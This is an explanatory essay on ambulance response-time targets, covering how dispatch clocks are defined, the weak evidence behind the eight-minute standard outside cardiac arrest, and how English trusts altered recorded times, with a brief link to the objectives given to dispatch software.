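# Response-time targets in emergency dispatch and the objectives given to AI systems

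## How emergency calls are ranked, answered and timed

Emergency medical dispatch means answering a call for an ambulance, deciding how urgent it is and choosing which vehicle to send. For about fifty years, governments have judged ambulance services mainly by how fast that vehicle arrives. They usually set a response-time target, which requires the service to reach a given share of calls within a fixed limit, often eight minutes. Some targets set an average response time instead. Response time runs from a defined clock start, such as when the call connects, to a defined clock stop, usually when the first vehicle arrives.

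Response-time targets are appealing because speed is easy to count and explain, and people want ambulances to arrive quickly. But the targets also changed how services recorded times, sorted calls and used their vehicles, and these changes are much easier to show than their effects on patients. The same problem now arises with software that can help to assess calls and assign ambulances, because somebody has to decide what it should aim for.

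### From connection to handover

When someone in England dials 999 for an ambulance, an operator at the telephone company BT puts the call through to the ambulance control room. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026), which sets out the rules English services follow when they report their times, defines T0 as the moment BT first tries to connect the call and T1 as the moment a call-taker picks up. According to the National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017), call-takers in 2015-16 answered half of all calls within about three seconds, but at five of the ten regional services the slowest 1% of callers waited a minute or more.

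The call-taker then triages the call, asking questions to decide how urgent it is. The first few are quick and meant to identify a patient who is dying now. *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in trials of this approach, most services were identifying around 75% of the most urgent calls and sending a vehicle before full triage had started. For everyone else, the call-taker works through scripted questions on a screen, using either the Medical Priority Dispatch System or NHS Pathways. The answers produce a code, which determines the call's category. Category 1 is for immediately life-threatening illness and injury, Category 2 for other emergencies, Category 3 for urgent calls and Category 4 for less urgent ones. A fifth category is for calls that a clinician can probably settle by telephone. *Response time targets*,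 a public guide from SECAmb, the ambulance service for England's south-east coast, puts stroke in Category 2, and the father's chest pain would most likely go there too.

After some Category 2 calls are coded, control rooms may delay dispatch for up to 5 minutes while a clinician reviews the details, and for another 10 while the call waits for a clinician to ring back. Under extreme pressure, these limits rise to 10 and 30 minutes. Otherwise, a dispatcher sends, or the dispatch system automatically sends, an ambulance, a paramedic alone in a car, or sometimes a helicopter or a trained volunteer. The crew either treats the patient on the spot or takes them to hospital.

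Another clock starts when the ambulance stops in the hospital's unloading bay or in the queue for it. It runs until staff have moved the patient onto hospital equipment and the crew has its own equipment back. The standard allows 15 minutes for this handover, and the National Audit Office gives a further 15 for making the vehicle ready. *National Ambulance Data to January 2025* (2025), from the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives, put the average handover that January at just under 39 minutes, and the average had never dropped below 15 since recording began. This time isn't included in the patient's own response time, but it adds to other patients' response times because an ambulance waiting outside a hospital cannot answer the next call.

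### Where the clock starts and stops

There is no natural point at which to start timing a response. A caller would start when she dials, but a dispatcher might fairly say that nobody can respond before knowing where to go and why. In England, the clock for a Category 1 call currently starts when the call is coded, when a vehicle is assigned, or 30 seconds after the call connects, whichever comes first. For Categories 2 to 4, the 30 seconds becomes 240, which Turner and colleagues had identified as the best allowance for finding out what is wrong without adding much risk. One odd consequence is that time in the telephone queue starts to count after 30 seconds if the patient turns out to be in cardiac arrest, but only after four minutes if he turns out to have had a stroke.

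Other rules start the clock at different points in the call. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes an older English definition that started the clock once the call-taker had the details of the call. A government review in 2005 moved the start to when the call connected. The National Audit Office found that in 2015-16 the clock started in Wales once the call-taker had established the location, in Scotland once they had the patient's main complaint, and in Northern Ireland once they had the telephone number, exact location and complaint. The auditors concluded that the four countries' results were not comparable.

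The timeline below shows how much this matters. The times are invented, and the ambulance makes the same journey in every row.

| Time since connection | What happens | Response time if the clock starts here |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | BT connects the call | 9:00 |
| 0:05 | The call-taker answers | 8:55 |
| 0:30 | Latest start for Category 1 in England | 8:30 |
| 0:50 | The call-taker confirms the location | 8:10 |
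| 2:00 | The call-taker has the main complaint and codes the call; a dispatcher assigns an ambulance | 7:00 |
| 9:00 | The ambulance comes within 200 metres of the patient | Clock stops |
| 10:30 | The crew reaches the patient | Not counted |

The same response can miss an eight-minute limit by a minute if the clock starts when the call connects, or meet it with a minute to spare if the clock starts when the call is coded, though the patient's experience is identical. Starting at connection measures the wait the caller experiences, but it also counts the time spent on the call-taker's questions, which gives the service a reason to send a vehicle before anyone knows what the problem is. Starting at coding removes that pressure to cut the questions short, but leaves the time they take out of the reported figure.

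The point at which the clock stops also varies. In England it stops when a tracked vehicle comes within 200 metres of the patient, though the crew may still have several flights of stairs to climb. A crew can also report its arrival by button or by voice, and if the scene is dangerous, reaching an agreed meeting point nearby counts as arrival. For Category 1 calls, a volunteer or firefighter also stops the clock if the service sent them with a defibrillator and oxygen, but a bystander with a defibrillator does not.

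The rule is stricter for Categories 2 to 4. If an emergency vehicle takes the patient to hospital, the clock stops only when that type of vehicle arrives, so a paramedic arriving in a car does not stop it. NHS England says this is to prevent services from sending a lone responder simply to stop the clock. Earlier rules used a second clock for transport. The most urgent calls had a 19-minute standard for the arrival of a vehicle able to carry the patient. A Department of Health letter about 2012/13 confirms that this clock started when someone asked for transport, which was not necessarily when the patient's family called.

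The clock can also restart when a call changes category. A patient might wait 50 minutes in Category 3 before a clinician rings back, reassesses them and moves the call to Category 1. If an ambulance arrives seven minutes after that change, the official response time is 7 minutes, although the patient has waited 57. There is a fair case for this, since a service cannot treat a call as life-threatening before it has reason to, but it makes the published average a misleading measure of how long people wait. The rules forbid changing the category once a vehicle has arrived.

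### The forms a target can take

England and Wales got their first national standards in 1974, when the health service took over ambulances from local councils and found that response standards varied for no good reason. They were called the ORCON standards, after the operational research consultancy study behind them. Bevan and Hamblin report that services in metropolitan areas had to reach 50% of emergency calls within 7 minutes and 95% within 14, while the limits elsewhere were 8 and 20 minutes. Ministers revised the standards after a review in 1990, according to Hansard (1994), the official record of Parliament. By 1996, a written answer in Hansard (1996) gave the rule as 50% within 8 minutes everywhere, and 95% within 14 minutes in towns or 19 in the country.

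The earlier standards all treated emergency calls as a single class. The next version required English services to sort calls into category A (possibly immediately life-threatening), B (serious) and C (neither), and to reach 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes by March 2001. This raised the required share from half to three quarters and made the result depend on which calls a service put into category A. Most of the evidence on the effects of targets concerns this rule.

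The United States has no federal law on ambulance response times, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *EMS Response Time Standards*, whose writer could find no state laws either. Local ordinances and contracts between local governments and ambulance companies set the limits instead. *Measuring Quality in Emergency Medical Services* (El Sayed, 2011) gives the common goal as responding to 90% of life-threatening calls in less than 9 minutes, or at most 8:59 in whole seconds. A City of Santa Ana contract in California allows 9:59 for the most urgent calls, with compliance tested every quarter, and the trade site EMS1 reported a Syracuse contract with a limit of 9 minutes for 90% of city calls.

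Unlike the British rules, Ontario's require municipalities to report two measures separately. The first is how often anyone equipped to defibrillate reached a cardiac arrest within six minutes, and the second is how often an ambulance crew reached the most urgent patients within eight. The Government of Ontario counts both from the time notice is received.

Averages and percentiles work differently from a pass mark, such as a target of responding to 75% of calls within 8 minutes. If ten calls have response times of 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 9 and 24 minutes, eight of them fall within 8 minutes, so the service exceeds the target. The mean is 8 minutes, and the 90th percentile, the time within which nine calls in ten got a response, is 9. If the slowest patient waits an hour instead of 24 minutes, the share within 8 minutes stays at 80% and the 90th percentile stays at 9, but the mean rises to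 11.6. If the 9-minute call is instead shortened by one minute, the share rises to 90%, while the mean falls only from 8 to 7.9. Taking that minute off any other call would lower the mean by the same amount but leave the share unchanged, so a manager's priorities would depend on which measure was used.

England now aims to respond to Category 1 calls in an average of 7 minutes, and to 90% of them within 15 minutes. For Category 2, the targets are an average of 18 minutes (temporarily relaxed to 30, according to SECAmb) and 40 minutes for 90% of calls. Categories 3 and 4 have no target for the average, only for 90% of calls, which is two hours for Category 3 and three for Category 4. Wales dropped its eight-minute target in 2025 and judges its new top category, Purple, which covers cardiac and respiratory arrest, first by how many patients regain a heartbeat.

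### Why eight minutes

The response-time targets are older than the medical argument for them. The 1974 standards already included limits of seven and eight minutes, and ministers later adjusted the limits for non-medical reasons. Hansard (1991) records that they relaxed the urban standards because traffic had grown denser and tightened the rural ones because the roads had improved.

The medical argument came from cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and the patient dies unless someone intervenes within minutes. Zahorka, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, trace the worldwide habit of measuring response time to a 1979 article by the physician Mickey Eisenberg, which linked shorter times to better survival. Eisenberg also warned that response time does not measure when resuscitation begins, but this caveat spread less widely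 than the finding. In a study of 604 patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, Eisenberg and colleagues recommended resuscitation within four minutes and definitive care within ten.

In Britain, the official case was that reaching 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes could save as many as 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 with acute heart attacks. Bevan and Hamblin connect this to an analysis of Scottish cardiac arrests in which 6% of patients survived to leave hospital. The analysts estimated that 8% would have survived if help had come in eight minutes, and 10% if it had come in five. These estimates support faster responses, but not eight minutes in particular, and a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians of a large Ontario study describes survival falling steeply over the first five minutes and then levelling off. Most likely, eight minutes was an inherited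 operating limit that services could plausibly meet, and the cardiac-arrest evidence was later used to justify it. The target then applied to every category A call, although most were not cardiac arrests.

### Proxies, errors and gaming

Response time is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the good an ambulance does. If two crews both arrive in six minutes, the one that misses a heart attack scores as well as the one that treats it.

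Over-triage means ranking a call as more urgent than the patient's condition warrants, as when a control room records a panic attack as a heart attack and sends the nearest free ambulance. Under-triage means ranking a call as less urgent than it should be, as when a caller describes a heart attack as indigestion and the patient is put in a two-hour queue. With the same questions and information, a control room can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

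Gaming, as distinct from error, means improving the measured result in ways that do not serve the measure's purpose, such as changing a recorded response time from 8:20 to 7:55 after the ambulance has left. Bevan and Hamblin report that inspectors found alterations of this kind in about a third of English ambulance services. An altered record proves that the figure is false, but not that a patient was harmed, because the alteration did not change when the ambulance arrived.

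Goodhart's law explains in general terms why such things happen. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about Britain's attempt to control inflation through money-supply targets, argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In old ambulance records, quick arrivals may go with higher survival, but once managers' jobs depend on the eight-minute figure, staff can raise it by re-timing calls without improving survival.

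Two steps in handling a call lend themselves to automation: assessing the call and assigning an ambulance. A call-assessment program uses the conversation or the call-taker's notes to estimate how ill the patient is. This estimate affects the call's category, and with it the time limit and sometimes when the clock starts. An assignment program selects which ambulance goes to which call, and often where idle ambulances should wait, which affects when the clock stops. Researchers who model ambulance services still mostly judge their results by time. Zahorka and colleagues closely examined 83 publications since 2018 and found that 70 used some measure of it.

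## Which patients benefit from a faster ambulance

Every response-time target is based on the assumption that patients do better when an ambulance arrives sooner. There is good evidence for this in cardiac arrest. For most other emergencies, researchers have compared faster and slower responses and found little or no difference in deaths, probably partly because a few minutes matter little to most patients. But control rooms also send their fastest help to the sickest people, so quick responses are often followed by bad outcomes, which can hide a real benefit.

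### Cardiac arrest

Pell, Sirel and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of reducing ambulance response times on deaths*, produced the Scottish estimates that ministers used to support the eight-minute target. They studied 10,554 cardiac arrests that crews had not witnessed but had reached within 15 minutes; 653 of the patients left hospital alive. They used half of the records to estimate how a longer response reduced a patient's chance of getting a shock from a defibrillator and, for those who got one, the chance of surviving. They allowed for other influences, such as where the arrest happened and whether a bystander had started resuscitation. In the other half, they shortened every response time by the same proportion until 90% were within eight minutes, which raised the predicted number of survivors from 327 to between 422 and 443. With 90% within five minutes, the prediction was between 513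 and 555.

The estimate is based on shrinking every response time in proportion, so cutting the 90th percentile from 14 minutes to 8 also cuts a 7-minute response to 4. Some of the predicted gain therefore comes from patients whom crews already reached quickly. A service that meets its target only by getting its 9-minute responses under 8 should not expect the same gain. The English target was also lower, requiring a response within eight minutes for 75% of calls rather than 90%.

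A Canadian study tested the eight-minute standard more directly. De Maio, Stiell and colleagues (2003), in *Optimal defibrillation response intervals for maximum out-of-hospital cardiac arrest survival rates*, followed 9,273 adults in 21 Ontario communities between 1991 and 1997, of whom 392 (4.2%) survived. They measured the time from the dispatch centre receiving the call to the arrival of anyone with a defibrillator, which could be a firefighter, and drew a survival function, a curve that gives the chance of survival for each response time. Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, print it as:

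s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.679 + 0.262t))

Here t is the response time in minutes, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. Each extra minute multiplies the odds of survival (survivors divided by deaths) by exp(−0.262), or 0.77. This matches the figure De Maio and colleagues report, and the formula also reproduces their survival percentages for response times from five to nine minutes.

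| Response time (minutes) | Survival from the formula | Percentage points lost by waiting one more minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.1% | 4.3 |
| 4 | 15.1% | 3.1 |
| 6 | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 5.9% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.6% | 0.8 |
| 12 | 2.1% | 0.5 |

The chance of survival falls gradually, with no sharp drop at eight minutes. A patient reached at 8:01 instead of 7:59 is about 0.05 percentage points less likely to survive, yet under an eight-minute target the first response is a failure and the second a success. Shortening a response from five minutes to four improves the chance of survival more than twice as much as shortening it from nine to eight, but only the second change raises the share of responses that meet the target. De Maio and colleagues concluded that their data did not support eight minutes as the best standard. They estimated that the Ontario communities would save 23 more lives a year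 by cutting the 90th-percentile response time from eight minutes to seven, or 86 more by cutting it to five.

The percentages in the table need care, though, because they depend on which response time is put into the formula. The average response in Ontario took 6.2 minutes, for which the formula gives 9% survival, but only 4.2% of patients survived. The formula gives 4.2% at 9.3 minutes, which was the 90th percentile. De Maio and colleagues therefore seem to have set the height of the curve to connect a community's 90th percentile with its overall survival rate, and they use it that way to estimate lives saved. Erkut and colleagues, who call the averaging behind the formula "ad-hoc", treat t as the response time for one patient. Used this way, the formula overestimates survival in 1990s Ontario, although the fall in the odds for each minute still holds.

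Survival has also risen since then. According to NHS England's *AQI Statistical Note* (2024), 9.2% of patients whom ambulance crews tried to resuscitate in 2023/24 were alive 30 days later. The figure was 29% for the Utstein group, the patients with the best prospects, whose collapse somebody saw and whose heart was in a rhythm that a shock can correct.

### How steep is the curve, and for whom?

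Other studies also find worse outcomes with longer response times, but the size of the effect varies. In *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention*, Goto, Funada and Goto (2018) analysed 553,426 cardiac arrests in Japan. Each extra minute cut the odds of being alive after a month without serious brain damage by 11%, compared with 23% for survival in Ontario, and the effect depended on what bystanders had done. *How Time to Prehospital Intervention Affects OHCA Survival for Different Subpopulations* (2018), based on 34,660 arrests, gives reductions of 7% to 16% per minute, depending on the group of patients. Current research on dispatch uses other survival curves. In *Selective Ambulance Dispatch under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty*, Lin, Long and Nguyen (2026) start from a model with 49% survival if resuscitation is immediate and 22% after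 four minutes.

Extending any of these curves far beyond the response times used to fit it is risky. For example, *Timing is survival*, a modelling study of four Norwegian municipalities, starts with a survival rate of 47.7% in Bergen, where the average response takes about 10 minutes, and assumes that survival changes by a constant proportion with each minute. Under that assumption, calling ten minutes earlier raises survival to 98.5%, and calling eleven minutes earlier would raise it above 100%. A logistic formula like the Ontario one cannot exceed 100%, but it can still be inaccurate for waits that the researchers rarely observed.

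Choosing a better threshold does not solve the problem either. Huang, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Response Time Threshold for Predicting Outcomes of Patients with Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, searched 6,742 Taiwanese cases for the response time that best separated survivors from those who died. That time ranged from 4.2 to 7.2 minutes depending on the circumstances of the arrest. If survival dropped at one fixed point, it should have varied less.

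The variation arises partly because, as Eisenberg warned, response time does not measure when resuscitation begins. It also does not measure how long the heart had already stopped when somebody called. An editorial published alongside the Ontario results, which AAFP summarizes, argued that the critical measurement was the time to the first shock. The clearest evidence for this comes from casinos, where security cameras recorded the moment of collapse and guards had defibrillators. According to Erkut and colleagues, 74% of patients who got a shock within three minutes of collapsing survived, compared with 49% of those who got one later.

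Ambulance services almost never know exactly when a patient collapsed. If a man collapses alone and his wife finds him twenty minutes later, he has almost no chance of survival even if the ambulance arrives four minutes after she calls. This fits data from the American registry CARES, in which survival falls significantly as response time increases when somebody saw the collapse and the rhythm was shockable, but hardly changes when nobody saw it. The same response time can therefore correspond to very different delays between collapse and treatment.

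*Journal of Paramedic Practice*'s *Spotlight on Research* reports that response times to cardiac arrests in Sweden doubled over 30 years while the chance of surviving rose substantially. Other improvements probably outweighed the slower arrivals, and an increase in bystanders giving chest compressions is an obvious candidate. Even so, among more than 20,000 Swedish cases from 2008 to 2017, survival for patients with a shockable rhythm was 44% when the ambulance came within six minutes and 25% when it took 10 to 15.

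All of these studies compare patients who happened to get faster or slower responses, so some other difference between them might explain the results. A project in Kanazawa, Japan, came closer to an experiment. The city fitted some ambulances with units that could control traffic signals, but only signals in the central area responded to them. *Implementation of the FAST emergency vehicle pre-emption system* (Inaba, Tanaka and colleagues, 2011) compares cardiac arrests attended by ambulances with and without the units. The equipped ambulances arrived sooner and more of their patients were alive a year later, but only in the central area. If the equipped ambulances had just had better crews, their patients should have done better in the outskirts too. Nobody assigned the ambulances at random, but the pattern is what you would expect if faster arrival improved survival.

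### Patients with other emergencies

Cardiac arrests are a small share of the calls that response-time targets cover. Of several studies on whether faster responses help emergency patients in general, most found that an eight-minute limit makes no detectable difference.

Pons, Haukoos and colleagues (2005), in *Paramedic Response Time*, looked back at 9,559 patients whom paramedics took to one urban hospital in 1998. They adjusted for age, sex, how ill the patient was, and the time spent at the scene and on the road. Patients reached within four minutes had about 30% lower odds of dying, but only those at intermediate or high risk benefited. With a cutoff of eight minutes, the odds ratio was 1.06, where 1 means no difference. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.80 to 1.42. The result does not support the eight-minute limit, but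 it is also compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

Blackwell and Kaufman (2002), in *Response time effectiveness*, found something similar in an American county of 620,000 people. Of the 5,424 patients whom ambulances took to a major trauma centre over six months, 71 died. The risk of death was 0.51% for patients reached in under five minutes and 1.58% for the others, and it stayed roughly constant beyond five minutes. Those percentages imply only about seven deaths in the faster group, so a few more there would have narrowed the difference considerably.

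Two studies of this kind agree on four or five minutes, which is suggestive, but both counted only patients whom an ambulance took to hospital. The results therefore exclude people who died at the scene, some of whom may have died because the crew came too late. This omission could make slow responses look safer than they were.

Averaging over all emergency patients can also hide a benefit to a few of them. Suppose that one emergency patient in 100 is in cardiac arrest, that arriving at eight minutes instead of nine saves 1.3% of those patients, and that nobody else benefits. Among 10,000 emergency patients, the faster response saves one or two lives. A study the size of Pons's would have almost no chance of detecting that, because ordinary variation in the number of deaths is far larger. We therefore can't use a finding of "no significant difference" to decide whether saving one or two lives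 is worth the cost of speeding up 10,000 responses.

Later work has not overturned the general finding. *Emergency medical services response time and mortality in an urban setting* (Blanchard, 2009) examined a cohort in Calgary. A recent review lists the 2012 journal article of the same title, by Blanchard and colleagues, among the studies that found no significant link between response time and survival. In Copenhagen, *Ambulance response times and 30-day mortality* (2024) reports an odds ratio of 1.00 for response time (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.00) after adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses and symptoms. The exception was cardiac arrest, where longer response times were associated with more deaths.

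The result for serious injury is more surprising, since the idea of a "golden hour" for getting patients to hospital is so well known. Sydney HEMS's *Scene time not linked to outcome in large cohort* (2010) describes a study of injured adults whose vital signs were already abnormal when crews examined them, 22% of whom died. The odds ratio for response time was again 1.00, and neither time at the scene nor time on the road made a difference. These patients were sick enough for a large benefit to show up if there was one. But they had many kinds of injury, and an average over all of them can hide the effect on any one kind. A patient bleeding heavily from a leg wound needs pressure on it at once, whereas someone with a broken pelvis may depend more on the surgeon.

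Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 studies, including the Calgary paper, with a total of 691,056 patients in *Association of ambulance and helicopter response times with patient survival*. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer a link between response time and survival. They rated the certainty of that evidence as very low, largely because 113 of the studies were observational.

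The review's pooled result for cardiac arrest is weak evidence because it combines studies that measured different things. Some researchers measured the effect of each additional minute, while others compared patients on either side of a cut-off, and the review itself notes that such results cannot sensibly go into one overall figure. The pooled odds ratio from 27 studies was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.21, which seems to cast doubt on the benefit of a faster response. But the studies disagreed so much that a standard measure of inconsistency, which runs from 0% to 100%, was 99.6%, so the pooled figure is not a good reason to set aside the large registries and the casino results. The review is more useful as a guide to what researchers have neglected. Of the 115 studies, 87 were about cardiac arrest and 13 about trauma, and its list of diagnoses has no separate entry for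 stroke, heart attack or falls.

### When the sickest patients get the fastest help

A simple comparison of fast and slow responses could give the wrong answer, even with perfect records and a huge number of patients, because control rooms try to reach the sickest patients first, who are also the most likely to die. Researchers call this confounding by indication, meaning that the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome.

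A hypothetical ambulance service has 2,000 patients, half of them very ill. A fast response lowers a very ill patient's risk of death from 30% to 20% but makes no difference to the others, 2% of whom die either way. The control room sends a fast response to 600 of the very ill patients and 400 of the less ill ones.

| | Fast response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill patients | 600, of whom 120 die (20%) | 400, of whom 120 die (30%) |
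| Less ill patients | 400, of whom 8 die (2%) | 600, of whom 12 die (2%) |
| All patients | 1,000, of whom 128 die (12.8%) | 1,000, of whom 132 die (13.2%) |

Fast ambulances would have saved 40 of the 132 patients who died after a slow response, but a researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that speed hardly matters. Now suppose that the control room gets better at spotting serious illness and sends fast help to 800 of the very ill patients and only 200 of the less ill ones. Total deaths fall from 260 to 240, but better triage also makes the raw figures more misleading. Of the patients with fast responses, 16.4% now die, compared with 7.6% of those with slow ones, so fast ambulances appear dangerous.

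Researchers deal with this by comparing patients who were equally ill, as in the separate rows of the table. That works only if the records show how ill people were before the ambulance came. Two patients with the same age, symptoms and call category may have sounded different on the telephone, and the dispatcher may have acted on the difference. Using measurements that the crew takes on arrival can also mislead. If a patient's blood pressure collapsed during a long wait, the record shows a sicker patient, and adjusting for that can hide the harm caused by the delay.

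Studies of cardiac arrest are less distorted by dispatchers sending the fastest help to the sickest patients, because every patient's heart has stopped. This might be one reason why they show a benefit from faster response so consistently, while studies of other conditions rarely do. Faster ambulances may not help patients with those other conditions, but ordinary ambulance records are a poor way to rule out a benefit.

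A better approach is to study delays unrelated to how ill the patient is. Elizabeth Ty Wilde did this in a 2013 article in *Health Economics*, using distance. Someone who lives further from an ambulance waits longer whether they have a heart attack or a sprained ankle, so delays caused by distance should not reflect the dispatcher's judgement of urgency. Wilde found that delay raises mortality.

This is stronger evidence about cause and effect than the studies of ordinary records, so it deserves more weight than one entry in a long list of mostly null results. The finding depends on the assumption that distance affects survival only through the wait for the ambulance. But people who live far from an ambulance may also live far from a hospital or be older, and either could affect their survival. A service also cannot tell from an average effect on deaths which patients to hurry for, since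 much of that effect could come from cardiac arrests.

Another way to avoid the problem is to study a sudden change to a whole system. In December 2022 the government put £700 million into getting patients out of English hospitals faster, so that emergency departments could take new arrivals from waiting ambulances. Yuan found that handover delays then halved and that the average response time for the most critical patients fell by 2.5 minutes. Thirty-day survival rose by 3.6%. Dispatchers' choices about individual patients cannot easily explain this improvement, but the hospitals had also become less crowded, which may have saved lives by itself. Yuan also compared the results with the weeks just before the money arrived, when winter pressure was high and some recovery might have come anyway. The study therefore supports relieving the whole system more clearly than it supports any particular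 response-time target.

### Seconds, minutes or hours

Cardiac arrest justifies a time standard in minutes, and the first few minutes matter most. An ambulance service should know the full spread of its response times to cardiac arrests, because a threshold captures little of what affects survival. An average is also inadequate, since it counts a minute saved at twelve minutes the same as one saved at four. Seconds matter because they add up, but no evidence supports treating a difference of a few seconds around a limit as success or failure. In the first minutes, the most effective help often comes from someone nearby with a defibrillator, well before any ambulance could arrive.

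The physiological case for similar urgency is strong for a blocked airway or catastrophic bleeding, because the patient can die within minutes and simple treatment can prevent it. The outcome studies do little to confirm or refute this, because they rarely separate such patients from the rest. Hansen and colleagues could pool only two studies of drowning, with 570 patients between them, and five of trauma.

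In a heart attack, unlike a cardiac arrest, the heart usually keeps beating. A blocked artery starves part of the heart muscle, and the main treatment is to reopen the artery in hospital. For the type of heart attack in which speed matters most, NHS England's *Statistical Note of AQI* (2024) puts the average time from the 999 call to that treatment at 2 hours 33 minutes in January 2024. One patient in ten waited more than 3 hours 40 minutes. Getting ambulances to these patients a minute sooner would shorten the average by less than 1%, while an extra hour's wait would lengthen it by about 40%. This suggests measuring the whole time from call to treatment, with limits set in tens of minutes or hours.

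A heart attack can turn into a cardiac arrest at any moment. Pell and colleagues found that 33% of patients survived if they arrested after the crew had reached them, compared with 6% if they arrested before. That is a good reason to get a defibrillator to someone with chest pain fairly quickly, even if the heart attack itself can wait a little longer. A study that counts only cardiac arrests already under way will therefore understate the benefit of fast responses.

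As with heart attack, the stroke treatment that changes the outcome depends on a hospital, where staff scan the patient's brain and then use a drug or procedure to reopen a blocked artery. The useful measure is again the time from the call, or from the first symptoms, to treatment. A single paramedic who arrives by car in seven minutes cannot scan the patient, and may achieve little if the ambulance to hospital comes an hour later. The nearest crew is also not always the best one to send. In *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty*, Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento (2026) give the example of a basic crew 10 minutes away and an advanced one 20 minutes away, either of which may be the better choice depending on the emergency. They add that for many conditions, nobody yet knows well how response time relates to outcome.

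Older people who have fallen are another large group for whom the delays that matter are long. Cannon, Shaw and colleagues note in *Ambulance response times and mortality in elderly fallers* that about a third of people aged 65 and over fall each year, and they focus on how long patients lie on the floor. Waiting twelve minutes instead of eight is unlikely to matter much to someone with a bruised hip, but a night on a cold floor clearly can. English control rooms often put these patients in Category 3, and we cannot tell from the mortality studies whether its two-hour standard is right. Average response times in the 115 studies that Hansen and colleagues reviewed ranged from about one minute to 49, and the American studies behind much of the scepticism about targets mostly compared waits of a few minutes with waits a few minutes longer.

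## Altered response times and reclassified calls

A response-time target can help patients only if the reported times are accurate. But an ambulance service can improve its figures without getting help to anyone sooner, by changing the time on a record, moving a call into another category or leaving a late call out of the count. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from England in the early 2000s, when the government put much more pressure on services to meet the eight-minute target than the other UK governments did.

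### One target in four countries

Wales adopted England's 75% target for category A calls with the same 2001 deadline, and Northern Ireland and Scotland followed with deadlines of 2005 and 2007–08. Only England used the target in a public ranking. From 2002 to 2005, every English ambulance trust (the NHS body that runs a local service) got a yearly rating of zero to three stars. A trust that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got no stars, however well it did on everything else, and its chief executive might lose their job.

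Bevan and Hamblin treat this as a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers created the groups to compare. In 2000–01, before the ratings began, 3 of 32 English trusts met the target, and the worst, London, reached only 42% of category A calls in time. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 trusts met it, and the worst reached 68%. Wales and Scotland stayed below 60%, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06. The Welsh government responded to its service's failures by lowering the target to 65% and then to 60%, but the service missed those targets too.

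The pattern within England also suggests that the ratings had an effect. The ratings gave trusts no credit for reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes. In every year from 2000–01 to 2004–05, only one trust reached 75% of those calls in that time. If better vehicles or more staff had made the whole service faster, more trusts should have improved on those calls too.

Some of the improvement on category A calls was clearly real. New managers in Essex bought vehicles and equipment, improved staffing and developed care outside normal hours. London followed a detailed improvement plan and went from 40% to 75.1%. In Wales, by contrast, auditors found inflexible shifts and old ambulances that often broke down, although the service spent more per head than rural services in England. These differences affect when ambulances actually arrive, not just the times recorded. Comparing England with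 Wales is less useful for working out which part of the English system worked, because trusts faced public embarrassment and threats to their chief executives' jobs at the same time. The English figures also came from the trusts that had the strongest reasons to exaggerate.

### A gap just after eight minutes

Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, which reviewed NHS care in England at the time, discovered that staff at one trust had "corrected" response times from just over eight minutes to eight or less. They then analysed the records of every English trust and found signs of the same thing in about a third of them. Hamblin worked on this analysis.

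The method works because ambulances would not normally arrive much more often at 7 minutes 55 seconds than at 8 minutes 5 seconds. If inspectors plot the number of category A calls against response time, the number should fall gradually after its peak, with some random variation. A sudden drop just after eight minutes suggests that somebody has recorded late responses as on time.

Where the records showed a clear break at eight minutes, the inspectors fitted a trend line to the number of calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00, giving more weight to response times with more calls. They extended the line to predict the number of calls between 8:01 and 9:00, then compared the prediction with the recorded number. The invented counts below show the same trust with honest records and after staff have shortened 60 of the recorded response times.

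| Recorded response time | Calls in honest records | Calls in altered records | Prediction from altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:01–7:20 | 120 | 140 | Used to fit the line |
| 7:21–7:40 | 110 | 130 | Used to fit the line |
| 7:41–8:00 | 100 | 120 | Used to fit the line |
| 8:01–8:20 | 90 | 50 | 110 |
| 8:21–8:40 | 80 | 65 | 100 |
| 8:41–9:00 | 70 | 65 | 90 |
| Total for 8:01–9:00 | 240 | 180 | 300 |

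In the unaltered records, the number of calls falls by 10 with each interval before eight minutes. Extending that trend predicts 90, 80 and 70 calls for the next three intervals, which matches the records. The same method applied to the altered records predicts 300 calls after eight minutes, but those records contain only 180.

Real counts vary around a trend, so the inspectors also calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the actual count 95% of the time if the trend continues. If the interval in the example ran from 260 to 340, a count of 180 would be very hard to attribute to chance. In most of the trusts where the inspectors judged the break significant, the actual count fell outside the interval.

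The gap in the example is 120 calls, although staff altered only 60, because each altered call moves from the minute after the threshold to the minute before, which raises the prediction. If staff had changed all 60 times to 7:55, the fitted line would slope upwards and the prediction would be even less accurate. The test is therefore good at detecting that something has happened at eight minutes, but the gap is a poor estimate of how many response times staff altered.

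The pattern of recorded response times also cannot show why staff recorded them that way. One trust had a spike at every whole minute because its recording systems were so poor that staff had entered many of the times by hand, to the nearest minute. The rounding made the figures less accurate, but it wasn't an attempt to meet the target. Manipulation can also go undetected if a trust starts every clock 30 seconds late, which would improve its results without creating any gap at eight minutes because all of its response times would shift together.

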